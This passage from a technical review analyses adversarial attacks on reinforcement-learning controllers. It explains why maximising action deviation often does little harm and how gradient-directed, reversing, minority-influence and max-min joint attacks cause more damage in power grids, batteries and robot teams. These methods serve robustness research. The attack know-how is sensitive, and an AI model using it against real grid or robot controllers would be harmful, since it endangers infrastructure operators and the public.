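In several of the comparisons so far, attacks that maximised action deviation did no more damage than random noise. Weak search procedures may be part of the reason, but even a perfect search would not solve the problem, because an agent's action can change a lot without much effect on the rest of the system. A short calculation with one compromised agent shows when this happens.

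### Harm to first order

Let $F(a)$ be the harm that follows when the compromised agent takes action $a$ in the current state and the other agents act as usual. $F$ could be a voltage error, a predicted safety cost or the expected loss of team reward. The attack changes the action from $a$ to $a + d$. If the change is small and $F$ is smooth, then

$$F(a+d) - F(a) \approx g^\top d = \|g\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta, \qquad g = \nabla_a F(a).$$

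The gradient $g$ gives the direction in which harm grows fastest, so the increase in harm depends on the length of the change $d$ and on how closely $d$ aligns with $g$, as measured by the angle $\theta$ between them. An attacker who maximises deviation considers only the length. Zhu and colleagues apply the same test to safety, calling a deviation cost-increasing when its inner product with the gradient of the predicted cost is positive.

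Suppose the attacker could cause any action within a distance $r$ of the normal one. All the actions at distance $r$ would tie for the largest deviation, but their effects would range from increasing harm by $r\|g\|$ to decreasing it by the same amount. For every $d$ that hurts the team, $-d$ is equally long and helps it. If the action consists of $n$ numbers and the attacker picks a direction at random, $\cos\theta$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.22 for 20 numbers. Half the time it is negative, and the deviation helps the team.

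In practice the attacker can't move the action equally far in every direction. A small perturbation $\delta$ of the observation changes the action by roughly $M\delta$, where the matrix $M$ describes how strongly the policy responds to each input. The largest deviation is in the direction where the policy is most sensitive to its observations. The harm also depends on how sensitive the system is to a change of action in that direction, so the perturbation that causes the largest deviation may not do the most harm. Training may even increase this mismatch, since it does little to keep the action steady in directions that don't affect the reward.

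An attacker who knows $g$ can combine the two. Under a limit of $\epsilon$ on each entry of the observation, the best perturbation to first order is

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(M^\top g),$$

which is one step of the fast gradient sign method with harm as the loss.

### An example with two kinds of power

A device on a small grid controls its real power $p$ and its reactive power $q$. At the most critical point of the grid, the voltage rises by 0.01 for each unit of $p$ and by 0.05 for each unit of $q$, so $g = (0.01, 0.05)$. Within the perturbation budget, the attacker can cause one of two changes:

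| Change in $(p, q)$ | Deviation $\lVert d\rVert$ | $\cos\theta$ | Voltage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.025 |

An attacker who maximises deviation changes the real power, which moves the voltage by 0.01. Changing the reactive power moves it by 0.025 with half the deviation. If the voltage started at 1.03 times its nominal value and the limit were 1.05, the real-power attack would raise it to 1.04, within the limit, and the reactive-power attack would raise it to 1.055, above the limit. The opposite change in reactive power, (0, −0.5), has the same deviation of 0.5 but would lower the voltage to 1.005, closer to its nominal value.

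The ranking by deviation also depends on units. Suppose the control software divides each quantity by the largest value it can take, 2 for $p$ and 0.5 for $q$. The deviations become 0.5 and 1.0, so the attacker now picks the reactive power, even though the grid is the same.

The same thing happens with the standard version of the deviation objective, the *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for single agents. For a policy with normally distributed actions and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the attack maximises $d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d$, which divides each squared component of the deviation $d$ by the variance of the policy's noise in that component. If the device's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in $p$ and 0.1 in $q$, the real-power change scores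 4 and the reactive-power change scores 25. With equal noise in both, the real-power change scores higher. Whether MAD finds the harmful action here therefore depends on how much randomness remains in each component after training.

### Four ways a large deviation can be wasted

Over a whole episode, the first-order change in harm is a sum over time steps,

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_t g_t^\top d_t,$$

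where $g_t$ measures the effect of the action at time $t$ on all the harm from then on. Every $d_t$ can be large while the sum stays small.

**The change is in a harmless direction.** The real power described above is one example. Another is a drone that spins in place. Its motor commands are far from normal, but it hits nothing.

**The largest deviation can come at a moment when it does little harm.** The gradient $g_t$ varies with the state. A wrong reactive-power setting at three in the morning, when the voltage is well inside its limits, may do no harm, but the same setting during the evening peak may trip a protection relay. An attacker who maximises deviation at every step treats the two moments alike. If the number of attacked steps is limited, this attacker will choose the steps where the policy is easiest to move.

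**The system saturates.** The linear approximation only holds for small changes. If the device in the example can supply only 0.3 more units of reactive power, a command for 0.5 more has the same effect as a command for 0.3 more, but still counts as a deviation of 0.5. Similarly, a command to charge a full battery has no effect. Harm can also level off. Once a robot has fallen over, for example, a larger deviation can't make it fall further. Harm can even peak at a moderate deviation. A car may hit a parked van if it steers slightly to the right, but turn safely into an empty side street if it steers sharply.

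**Later steps can undo the deviation.** Many physical systems respond to the running total of an agent's actions. Suppose an attack makes a battery charge one unit too much in one hour and one unit too little in the next. After ten hours of this, the stored energy is the same as it would have been without the attack. A constant error of 0.2 units in one direction would have shifted it by 2 units. The alternating attack has five times the deviation at every step, and the objective does not penalize the alternation because $d$ and $-d$ score the same.

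Timing can also reverse the direction in which the attacker should push. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a task of two successive choices. The numbers here are only illustrative. An agent can stop and collect a reward of 6, or continue to a second choice between rewards of 10 and 0. Without an attack, it continues half the time and then takes the 10 with probability 0.8, for an average reward of 7. The attacker can shift each probability by up to 0.4.

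Continuing is normally the better option, worth 8 on average. An attacker who makes the best action less likely at each step lowers the chance of continuing to 0.1 and the chance of taking the 10 to 0.4, which reduces the average reward to 5.8. But the attack on the second choice reduces the value of continuing to 4, making it the worse option. *Raising* the chance of continuing to 0.9 therefore does more damage, reducing the average reward to 4.2. Both attacks shift the first choice by the same amount, so a deviation objective scores them equally. Sun and colleagues prove that several common rules of thumb, including maximising the difference between policies, miss the worst attack in some tasks.

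### Length still matters once the direction is right

The same paper also proves a result in favour of large deviations. Of all the policies that an attacker can produce with permitted perturbations, some lie on the outer boundary, where no reachable policy is further from the normal one in the same direction. At least one worst-case policy always lies on that boundary, so an attacker can search over directions alone and push as far as the budget allows in each.

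Their attack therefore has two parts. A learned *director* observes the state and outputs a direction in which to change the action probabilities. The *actor*, a gradient search, then searches for the perturbation that moves the policy furthest in that direction. The agent acts, and the director learns from the negative of the agent's reward. For a video game with 18 possible actions, the director outputs only 18 numbers, whereas an attacker that learned the perturbation itself would have to output an entire image.

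The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the attacker changes action probabilities. When actions are continuous, the director picks a target action and the actor gets as close to it as possible, so the attack no longer maximizes the size of the deviation.

Sun and colleagues compared this directed attack with the largest deviation against single agents, using equal perturbation budgets. In the game Boxing, an agent that normally scored 96 still scored 95 under the largest deviation, the same as under random noise, but only 19 under the directed attack. In Pong, an agent trained with a deep Q-network scored 21 without an attack, 15 under the largest deviation and −21, the lowest possible score, under the directed attack. For a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward fell from 5,687 to 1,759 under the largest deviation and to −2,580 under the directed attack.

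The gap is sometimes narrower. In Seaquest, one agent's score fell from 1,752 to 46 under the largest deviation and to 4 under the directed attack. The directed attack also requires more of the attacker, who must see the reward and train the director in the environment.

### A building that changed nearly every decision

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) measures the gap between changed actions and their physical effect in CityLearn, a simulator of building energy use that runs on recorded data. The attack targeted one controller, which ran the battery of a single building, so the results are not direct evidence about teams. The controller received 31 inputs, including weather, electricity price and the battery's charge, and chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging.

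They scored the building's electricity consumption, its daily peaks and its *ramping*, the fluctuation of its demand over time. A score of 1 equals the performance without a learned controller, and lower is better:

| Attack on the 20-level controller | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Any other action, method 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Any other action, method 2 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
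| Learned worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The two untargeted methods, for which any action other than the normal one counts as a success, changed about 99 per cent of the controller's decisions. But consumption stayed below what it would have been with no controller. A typical successful attack made the battery charge at a slightly different level, which hardly affects the building.

For the targeted attack, Broda-Milian and colleagues took the target actions from a learned worst policy, as Lin and colleagues had done. All three scores at least tripled, but the comparison is unfair because the targeted perturbations were about ten times larger. They changed the temperature readings by several degrees at every step, which an operator could easily notice.

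A further experiment with equal budgets separates the choice of objective from the size of the perturbation. It used a simple change of objective: the attacker tries to make the controller discharge when it would have charged, and charge when it would have discharged. Broda-Milian and colleagues call this the *bifurcation* method. They tested it on the 20-level controller and on one that outputs a continuous amount, with a limit of 0.05 on each input:

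| Controller and attack | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| Continuous, reversing | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| 20 levels, direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| 20 levels, reversing | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

The direct attack on the continuous controller uses a plain deviation objective, maximising the distance between the normal and attacked outputs. The controller's single output can only rise or fall, and the direct attack seldom reversed the battery's operation. The reversing attack, which fixes the sign of the change, was far more harmful. Some of the difference in harm may come from the search, since the published procedure starts at the true observation, where the usual measures of deviation have no gradient.

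The reversing attack uses neither a critic nor the reward. The attacker only needs to know that charging and discharging are opposites, which gives a crude estimate of the direction of $g$. The attack still raised the continuous controller's score for daily peaks from 1.11 to 1.93.

### Adversarial Minority Influence

The same objection applies when the attacker measures deviation in the other agents' actions. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) discuss an earlier attack on two-player games that tried to change the opponent's actions as much as possible. They point out that larger deviations need not be strategically worse. They also argue that a cooperative team will not necessarily fail because its agents' actions change arbitrarily or look bad for one agent alone. The attacker has to lead the agents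 into choices that are bad in combination.

The attack, Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), is named after the social psychology of small groups that sway a majority. The attacker fully controls one agent's actions but cannot alter what the benign agents observe, and it doesn't know their network weights or reward. During training, usually in a simulator, the attacker can see the full state and its own reward, which measures how badly the team does. After deployment, the compromised agent acts only on its own observations.

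**Measuring influence in one direction.** Li and colleagues begin with mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two agents' behaviour is related. Let $a_c$ be the compromised agent's action, $\mathbf{a}_{-c}$ the benign agents' current actions and $a_i'$ the next action of benign agent $i$. Then

$$I(a_c; a_i' \mid s, \mathbf{a}_{-c}) = \mathcal{H}(a_i' \mid s, \mathbf{a}_{-c}) - \mathcal{H}(a_i' \mid s, a_c, \mathbf{a}_{-c}),$$

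where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the amount that knowledge of $a_c$ reduces the uncertainty about what agent $i$ will do next.

An attacker can make this number large without affecting the benign agents. Their policies no longer change, so the easiest way to reduce the last term is for the compromised agent to adapt its actions until they predict what the others were going to do anyway. Li and colleagues call this majority influence and drop the term. The remaining term is the uncertainty about agent $i$'s next action, averaged over the compromised agent's possible actions. Maximising it pushes agent $i$ towards choosing uniformly at random.

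This term is not a pure measure of influence either, because an agent that behaves erratically whatever the attacker does will score high. This matters less in the full attack, because Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a specific target for each agent.

**Learning the targets.** A second reinforcement learning agent, the *targeted adversarial oracle*, sees the full state and proposes a target action for every benign agent at every step. It doesn't act in the environment itself and affects events only through the compromised agent, which earns a bonus when the benign agents' predicted actions are close to the targets. The oracle learns by trial and error which targets give the attacker a high reward. It can set drastic targets if the compromised agent strongly affects its teammates, or smaller changes that still do damage if the effect is weak.

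**Combining the two.** The compromised agent learns from the reward

$$r_t^{\mathrm{AMI}} = r_t^{c} + \lambda \sum_{i} \mathrm{sim}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi_c}\big[p_\phi(a_i' \mid s_t, \tilde a, \mathbf{a}_{-c})\big],\; \tau_i\Big).$$

The first term, $r_t^c$, rewards the attacker for harming the team. In the second, $p_\phi$ is a network trained on observed play to predict agent $i$'s next action, $\tau_i$ is the oracle's target, and $\mathrm{sim}$ grows as the prediction approaches the target. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of this bonus. Influence on the other agents is thus an auxiliary reward, added to the reward for harm. With $\lambda = 0$, the method reduces to the adversarial policy of Gleave and co-workers, which is trained on harm alone.

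Li and colleagues tested AMI on six StarCraft II tasks and six tasks in which several agents each control some joints of one simulated robot. They compared it with three attacks adapted from two-player games and one designed for teams. AMI did best in 10 of the 12 tasks, over five training runs each.

On the StarCraft II map 10m vs 11m, the benign units under attack split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. They also spread their fire over many enemies instead of destroying them one after another. This matches the oracle's targets, which at the start encouraged some units to move north while others went directly east, and later directed individual units at different enemies. These actions need not look very unusual for a single unit, but together they prevent the team from concentrating its strength.

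They then tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place, with one robot compromised. They ran each method ten times. The attacker's reward grows with the distances between the robots, and AMI's reward was on average 5.43 higher than that of the best alternative, a statistically significant difference. In the runs shown for the other attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the rest gathered as usual. AMI lured one benign robot away from the group to join the compromised one. This effect was limited, since the other eight could still gather.

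Li and colleagues tested each component in an ablation on two of the simulated tasks. The attack became weaker on both when they removed the targets and rewarded the compromised agent for making its teammates' actions more random. It also became weaker when they put the majority-influence term back. On the simulated robot, the version with that term did worse than the attack trained on harm alone, so a badly chosen measure of influence can be worse than none. Giving influence more weight did not always help either. Among the weights tested, the best values of $\lambda$ were 0.1 in StarCraft II and 1 for the simulated robot.

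### When deviation is a good proxy

Deviation remains a common objective largely because the attacker needs no reward function, critic or definition of harm. *BadWAM* (2026) describes an attack on robot controllers that predict future camera images along with their next movements. The attacker alters the camera input to maximise the distance between the normal and the attacked sequence of commands, without labels for correct actions or successful tasks. The attack reduced one controller's success rate from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent.

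Critics are the obvious alternative, but they can be inaccurate, and Zhang and colleagues add that many training methods don't produce a suitable one. PPO, the single-agent version of MAPPO, learns the value of states but not of actions. If an attacker searches for a false observation with a low state value, the result describes a bad situation but may not make the agent act badly in the real one.

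There is also a mathematical reason why deviation can work. If the normal action $a$ is the best one for the reward, and harm means lost reward, then $F$ is at a minimum and $g = 0$, provided the action is not at the edge of its range. The first-order term vanishes, leaving

$$F(a+d) - F(a) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top K d,$$

where $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. At a minimum, no direction reduces harm, and harm grows with the square of the deviation. If $K$ is about equally large in all directions, the largest deviation is also close to the most harmful one. If some directions are flat, the attacker can still waste the whole budget on them.

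*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) gives a related condition for policies that choose at random. The paper's theorem covers optimal policies whose action probabilities are a soft-max of the action values, so that an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. The attacker can then read relative values off the policy and needs no critic. Minimising the expected value amounts to

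$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid o+\delta)\,\log \pi(a \mid o),$$

which makes likely the actions that the agent normally takes least often. This sum, with its sign reversed, is one of the two parts of the KL divergence from the attacked policy to the normal one, so the two objectives are close relatives.

Both arguments apply only when the policy is nearly optimal and the reward measures the harm. They don't justify using deviation to find, say, voltage violations that the reward doesn't penalise. For such violations, $g$ is generally not zero, and the direction matters again.

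Zhang and colleagues also justify MAD with an upper bound on the damage, much like the later one for SAJA. The loss in value is at most $\alpha$ times the largest total variation distance between the normal and the attacked policy, the greatest change in the probability of any set of actions. Here

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max},$$

and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. The loss can never exceed 200 times $R_{\max}$, however, because the discounted return lies between −100 and 100 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only when the attack changes these probabilities by less than about one percentage point. That can reassure a defender whose policy hardly moves, but it is no help to an attacker.

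How well the proxy works in practice varies with the task. Zhang and colleagues attacked three simulated walking or hopping robots, each controlled by a single agent, and measured the average reward per episode:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Attack with a newly trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

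On Humanoid, MAD did nearly as much damage as the attack guided by a critic, probably because a two-legged robot with many joints has far more ways to fall than to stay upright. On Walker2d, MAD did no more damage than noise, even though a perturbation within the same budget could cut the reward by 80 per cent. A tester who relied on MAD alone would have judged that controller robust.

Zhang and colleagues trained the critic in the last column separately, after the robot's original training, from recordings of the finished policy and its rewards. They added a penalty that kept the critic's estimates from jumping when an action changed slightly. An attacker who can see the rewards can therefore use objectives other than deviation, even without access to the original critic. If the rewards are hidden, recorded demonstrations can supply a substitute score for unsafe observations, as in *Demonstration-Guided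 Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*.

Recent test suites include deviation alongside other attack objectives. One of the five objectives in *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for continuous control, maximises the KL divergence between the normal and the attacked policy. An attack can increase that divergence either by shifting the average action or by changing the spread of the actions around the same average.

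## How do the effects of several agents cancel?

An attacker who compromises several agents has to choose their changes together to avoid *cancellation*, which occurs when the effects of compromised agents offset one another. For example, two generators might push the same voltage in opposite directions. *Compensation* occurs when benign agents or other controllers respond in a way that offsets the attack. Because it depends on how the rest of the system behaves, the attacker can only predict it and plan around it.

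### An example with three agents

Suppose three generators affect one voltage equally, and harm is the absolute value of the sum of the changes in their output. Agents 1 and 2 are compromised and agent 3 is benign. Within the perturbation budget, the attacker can change agent 1's action by −1.0 or +0.8 and agent 2's action by +1.0 or −0.8.

| Attack | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Harm | Harm if agent 3 corrects by 0.5 |
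|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 only, largest deviation | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both agents, largest deviation of each | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents, joint objective | +0.8 | +1.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

With the deviation objective, compromising a second agent makes the attack useless. With the joint objective, agent 1 deviates less, and the attack does harm of 1.8.

Measuring harm instead of deviation would not help an attacker who treats the agents separately, because the most harmful direction for one agent depends on what the other does. Taken alone, agent 1 does more harm with −1.0 than with +0.8, and agent 2 does more harm with +1.0 than with −0.8. The attacker would therefore pick the same two changes, which sum to zero.

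Agent 3's correction reduces the harm from 1.8 to 1.3, but probably after a delay. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, so agent 3 can respond only when a later voltage reading shows the attack's effect.

When there is a safety threshold, changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose a relay disconnects the line only if the sum exceeds 1.0. Neither a change of +0.8 by agent 1 nor a change of +1.0 by agent 2 disconnects the line on its own. Together they exceed the threshold by 0.8, and even after agent 3's correction they exceed it by 0.3. An engineer who tested one agent at a time would find no violation.

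### Cross terms between agents

To first order, the harm from several small changes is the sum of each agent's own term $g_i^\top d_i$, by the same derivation as for one agent. Cancellation can occur even here, if one agent's term is positive and another's negative. The second-order approximation adds terms that belong to pairs of agents:

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_i g_i^\top d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i d_i^\top K_{ii}\, d_i + \sum_{i<j} d_i^\top K_{ij}\, d_j$$

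The matrix $K_{ij}$ describes how a change by agent $j$ alters the effect of a change by agent $i$. If harm in the example were the square of the sum, it would be

$$(d_1 + d_2)^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2 d_1 d_2.$$

The squared sum of two agents' deviations is $(d_1 + d_2)^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2 d_1 d_2$. For deviations of −1.0 and +1.0, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For +0.8 and +1.0, it is 0.64 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.24. The usual deviation objective for several agents, $\sum_i \|d_i\|^2$, treats the agents separately, so it leaves out the cross term $2 d_1 d_2$.

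Cancellation wastes a larger share of the attack as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of $m$ compromised agents can push the voltage by 1 in either direction, and the directions are more or less random under separate objectives. The total push is then typically about $\sqrt{m}$. For ten agents that is about 3.2, while a coordinated attack reaches 10.

### Measuring the interaction

Zhu and colleagues define the interaction for changes of any size, using the critic $Q_C$ that predicts the safety cost. Let $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ be the increase in predicted cost when all compromised agents change their actions together. Let $\Delta_i$ be the increase when only agent $i$ changes its action and the other compromised agents act normally. The *non-separable safety coupling* is the difference

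$$\Delta_{\text{NSSC}} = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_i \Delta_i.$$

Suppose harm is the size of the summed changes, and coupling is the harm of two changes together minus the harm of each alone. Changes of −1.0 and +1.0 then have a coupling of 0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −2.0, so they cancel. Changes of +0.8 and +1.0 have a coupling of 1.8 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 0, so their effects add up. If only the excess over a threshold of 1.0 counts as harm, this second pair has a coupling of 0.8 − 0 − 0 = +0.8, because neither change is harmful alone but their sum is.

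Zhu and colleagues then prove that

$$J_{\text{joint}} \ge J_{\text{ind}} + \Delta_{\text{NSSC}}(a^{\text{ind}}).$$

Here $J_{\text{joint}}$ is the largest increase in cost from choosing the agents' actions jointly, $a^{\text{ind}}$ is the set of actions chosen separately for each agent, and $J_{\text{ind}}$ is the sum of the increases that each of those actions would cause alone. In the example, where harm is the size of the sum, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.

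The best joint choice of actions does at least as much harm as separately chosen actions, whatever the sign of the coupling. They conclude this only for coupling that is not negative, but the condition is unnecessary. The right side equals the actual joint effect of the separately chosen actions, which a joint attacker could also choose. Joint optimisation has a clear advantage precisely when the coupling is strongly negative, as in the example.

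### Do benign agents offset an attack?

Zhu and colleagues call compensation by benign agents *Cooperative Resistance*. They define it as any change $\nu$ in the benign agents' actions that lowers the predicted safety cost to first order. Their lemma says that for every small change $d$ by the compromised agents that raises the cost, there is a benign response that offsets it:

$$g_B^\top \nu = -\, g_C^\top d$$

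The vectors $g_B$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of the predicted cost with respect to the actions of the benign and compromised agents, respectively. The lemma applies when the team is exactly at a safety limit, the predicted cost is smooth there, and the benign agents can affect that cost, so $g_B \neq 0$.

Under these assumptions, the benign agents respond by moving against $g_B$ far enough to lower the cost by as much as the attack raises it. They must move farther if they affect the cost less. If the attack raises the cost by 0.4 and $g_B$ has length 0.1, the response needs a length of 4, which may be more than the benign agents can manage.

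The lemma shows that an offsetting response exists near the normal actions, but not that trained agents make it. The proof in the appendix assumes that benign agents know the compromised agents' actions and then choose the response with the highest reward that stays within the safety limit. Deployed agents instead follow fixed policies based on their own observations, without knowing what a compromised teammate is doing at that moment.

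*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a small experiment. The researchers trained two agents with QMIX to touch two buttons on a 10 × 10 grid within 20 steps. Each agent learned to take the shortest path to the button near it. The researchers then made one agent stand still for the whole episode. The other agent touched its own button and wandered about, although it could have gone on to the second one. It observed only its own location, so it could not see that its partner was standing still.

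When Zhao and colleagues included such crashes in training, the healthy agent learned to touch both buttons. It still could not see its partner, but this route worked whether or not the partner had crashed.

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also teaches teams to compensate for faulty members by making agents fail during training. One learned component decides when a fault occurs and which agent it affects, a second controls the faulty agent, and the rest of the team learns to respond. Under faults, this training raised the final return of QMIX teams by 11 per cent in a traffic task, 21 per cent in a pursuit task and 45 per cent in a foraging task. In StarCraft II the gain was 115 per cent for a team of three marines but only 9 per cent for a team of eight. Mguni and colleagues point out that one failure matters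 more in a small team, which has few spare members. The team of eight probably lost less to the faults, so the training had less to recover.

Benign agents can also worsen the effect of an attack. In one StarCraft II battle that Zhao and colleagues describe, marines had to take turns drawing enemy fire. When one marine acted randomly, a benign marine near it also stopped acting sensibly. The attack by Li and colleagues exploits such reactions, as when its compromised robot lured a benign one away from the group. On a power grid, controllers that overreact can amplify a disturbance. Attacks can also target the agents that do help. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on those that respond to the first attacked agent.

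### An attack that anticipates the response

Zhu and colleagues' own method, the *MinMax Attack*, chooses target actions for all compromised agents together and assumes that the benign agents will respond as well as they can:

$$\mathbf{a}_C^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_C}\; \min_{\nu}\; Q\big(s,\, \mathbf{a}_C,\, \{a_j + \nu_j\}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\nu_j\|_2 \le \alpha \sigma_j$$

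The compromised agents' actions are $\mathbf{a}_C$, and benign agent $j$'s normal action is $a_j$. The response $\nu_j$ is limited to $\alpha$ times $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of agent $j$'s action.

In the three-agent example, the inner minimum can change the attacker's choice. A joint attacker has two equally harmful options: +0.8 and +1.0, which sum to +1.8, or −1.0 and −0.8, which sum to −1.8. Suppose agent 3 is close to its maximum output, so it can lower its output by 0.5 but raise it by only 0.1. It can then reduce the harm of the positive attack to 1.3, but that of the negative attack only to 1.7, so a max-min attacker picks the negative attack.

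This caution can also reduce the harm the attacker does. Suppose a third option did harm of 2.0 if agent 3 did not respond and 1.5 if it did. The max-min attacker would still pick the negative attack, so whenever agent 3 failed to respond, the harm would be 1.8 instead of 2.0.

The attack has two stages at each time step. The first stage looks for the target actions by alternating between the two sides. It makes ten small updates to the benign response, each of which lowers the critic's prediction, and then one update to the target actions, which raises it. By default it repeats this five times. The second stage searches for perturbations that bring the compromised agents' actions as close as possible to their targets:

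$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \big\|\pi_i(o_i + \delta_i) - a_i^{*}\big\|_2^2$$

Unlike the deviation objective, this loss generally has a useful gradient at the true observation. However, the first stage searches the whole range of actions without checking which ones the perturbations can induce, so the attack may choose targets it can rarely achieve. This happened to Lin and colleagues in StarCraft II.

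The method has two versions, one that uses the critic for safety cost and one that uses the critic for reward, like the earlier attack that maximises predicted reward. In the reward version, the inner minimum no longer represents compensation, because it selects responses by the benign agents that lower the *reward*, whereas Cooperative Resistance means a response that lowers the cost.

### The quadratic bound

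Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the increase in expected safety cost from one attacked step:

$$\Delta V_C \le 2 m^2 \epsilon L\, c_{\text{ind}} \Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

$L$ limits how fast an agent's action probabilities change with its observation, $c_{\text{ind}}$ limits the influence of a single agent, and $p$ is the highest probability with which any joint action leads to an unsafe state. The bound is quadratic in the number of compromised agents $m$ and linear in the budget $\epsilon$, which suggests that compromising more agents may increase the cost more than enlarging the perturbations.

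An upper bound can't rule out that the agents' effects cancel, since an attack whose effects cancel completely also satisfies it. The lower bound in the appendix has the same size but is negative, so the analysis even allows the attack to reduce the cost.

The square comes from multiplying two worst cases. The perturbations shift the compromised agents' joint action probabilities by at most $mL\epsilon$, and changing the actions of $m$ agents alters the predicted cost by at most $m$ times the limit for one agent. The same assumptions give a tighter result if one replaces the normal policies with the attacked ones one agent at a time. Each replacement shifts one agent's probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$, so it changes the expected cost by at most $L\epsilon$ times the single-agent limit. Adding up the $m$ replacements gives

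$$\Delta V_C \le m\, \epsilon L\, c_{\text{ind}} \Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

which is linear in $m$. Coupling between agents doesn't invalidate this, because the single-agent limit holds for every combination of the other agents' actions.

The measured costs are also far from quadratic. They come from the six-agent robot-hand task described earlier, with the same perturbation budget. The figures are increases in safety cost over the team without an attack, for the version of the MinMax Attack that uses the cost critic:

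| Training algorithm | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 |

Quadratic growth would make the last column nine times the first. The largest observed ratio is 3.2, for WCMASAC, and MACPO's is 1.6.

Even the growth that did occur need not come from interaction. The cost in this task depends on one finger of one hand, and Zhu and colleagues chose the compromised agents at random. If one of the six agents controls that finger, it is compromised one time in six when one agent is chosen and half the time when three are chosen.

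### Three compromised agents in the hand task

With three of the six agents compromised, the average safety cost per episode was as follows, with its spread after the ± sign:

| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Largest deviation | Highest predicted cost | MinMax, cost critic | MinMax, reward critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 ± 45.9 | 97.6 ± 42.0 | 122.6 ± 38.6 | 129.8 ± 41.5 | 122.5 ± 43.9 |
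| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 ± 9.3 | 21.4 ± 9.6 | 12.9 ± 2.8 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 ± 3.4 | 16.2 ± 7.2 | 20.8 ± 8.8 | 26.3 ± 12.7 | 23.6 ± 7.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 ± 14.4 | 39.7 ± 7.6 | 42.2 ± 8.3 | 46.8 ± 11.5 | 50.1 ± 12.2 |

The attack objectives differed most in their effects on MAPPO-Lag. The team never broke the safety limit under the deviation attack, but the attack on predicted cost raised the cost to 18.6 and the MinMax Attack raised it to 21.4. The MinMax Attack again did not lower the team's reward, which was 626.6 with the attack and 618.7 without it.

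The deviation attack probably had a cost of zero because this team kept well away from the limit, and only a perturbation aimed at the limit could push it across. Cancellation is a less likely explanation, since the same attack also had a cost of zero with one compromised agent, when there was nothing to cancel, and so did random noise.

Against MACPO, random noise did almost as much damage as the MinMax Attack, with a cost of 128.8 against 129.8. The two differed mainly in reward, which fell from 526.3 to 497.4 under noise but was 537.6 under the MinMax Attack. An operator would be more likely to notice the noise, although rewards varied by more than 50, so the drop might not stand out in a single episode. For HASAC-Lag, noise again matched the cost-critic version, with a cost of 46.9 against 46.8.

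The MinMax Attack's lead over the attack on predicted cost is small compared with the spreads, so Zhu and colleagues also tested the paired differences. For MAPPO-Lag with three compromised agents, the lead was 2.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 5.57. They made 24 such comparisons across the four algorithms, one to three compromised agents and the two critics. The MinMax version's lead was significant at the 5 per cent level in all 24 one-sided tests, but the confidence interval includes zero in seven of them. A strict correction for 24 tests would leave four significant results. The lead is probably real overall, but it is modest and uncertain in any one setting.

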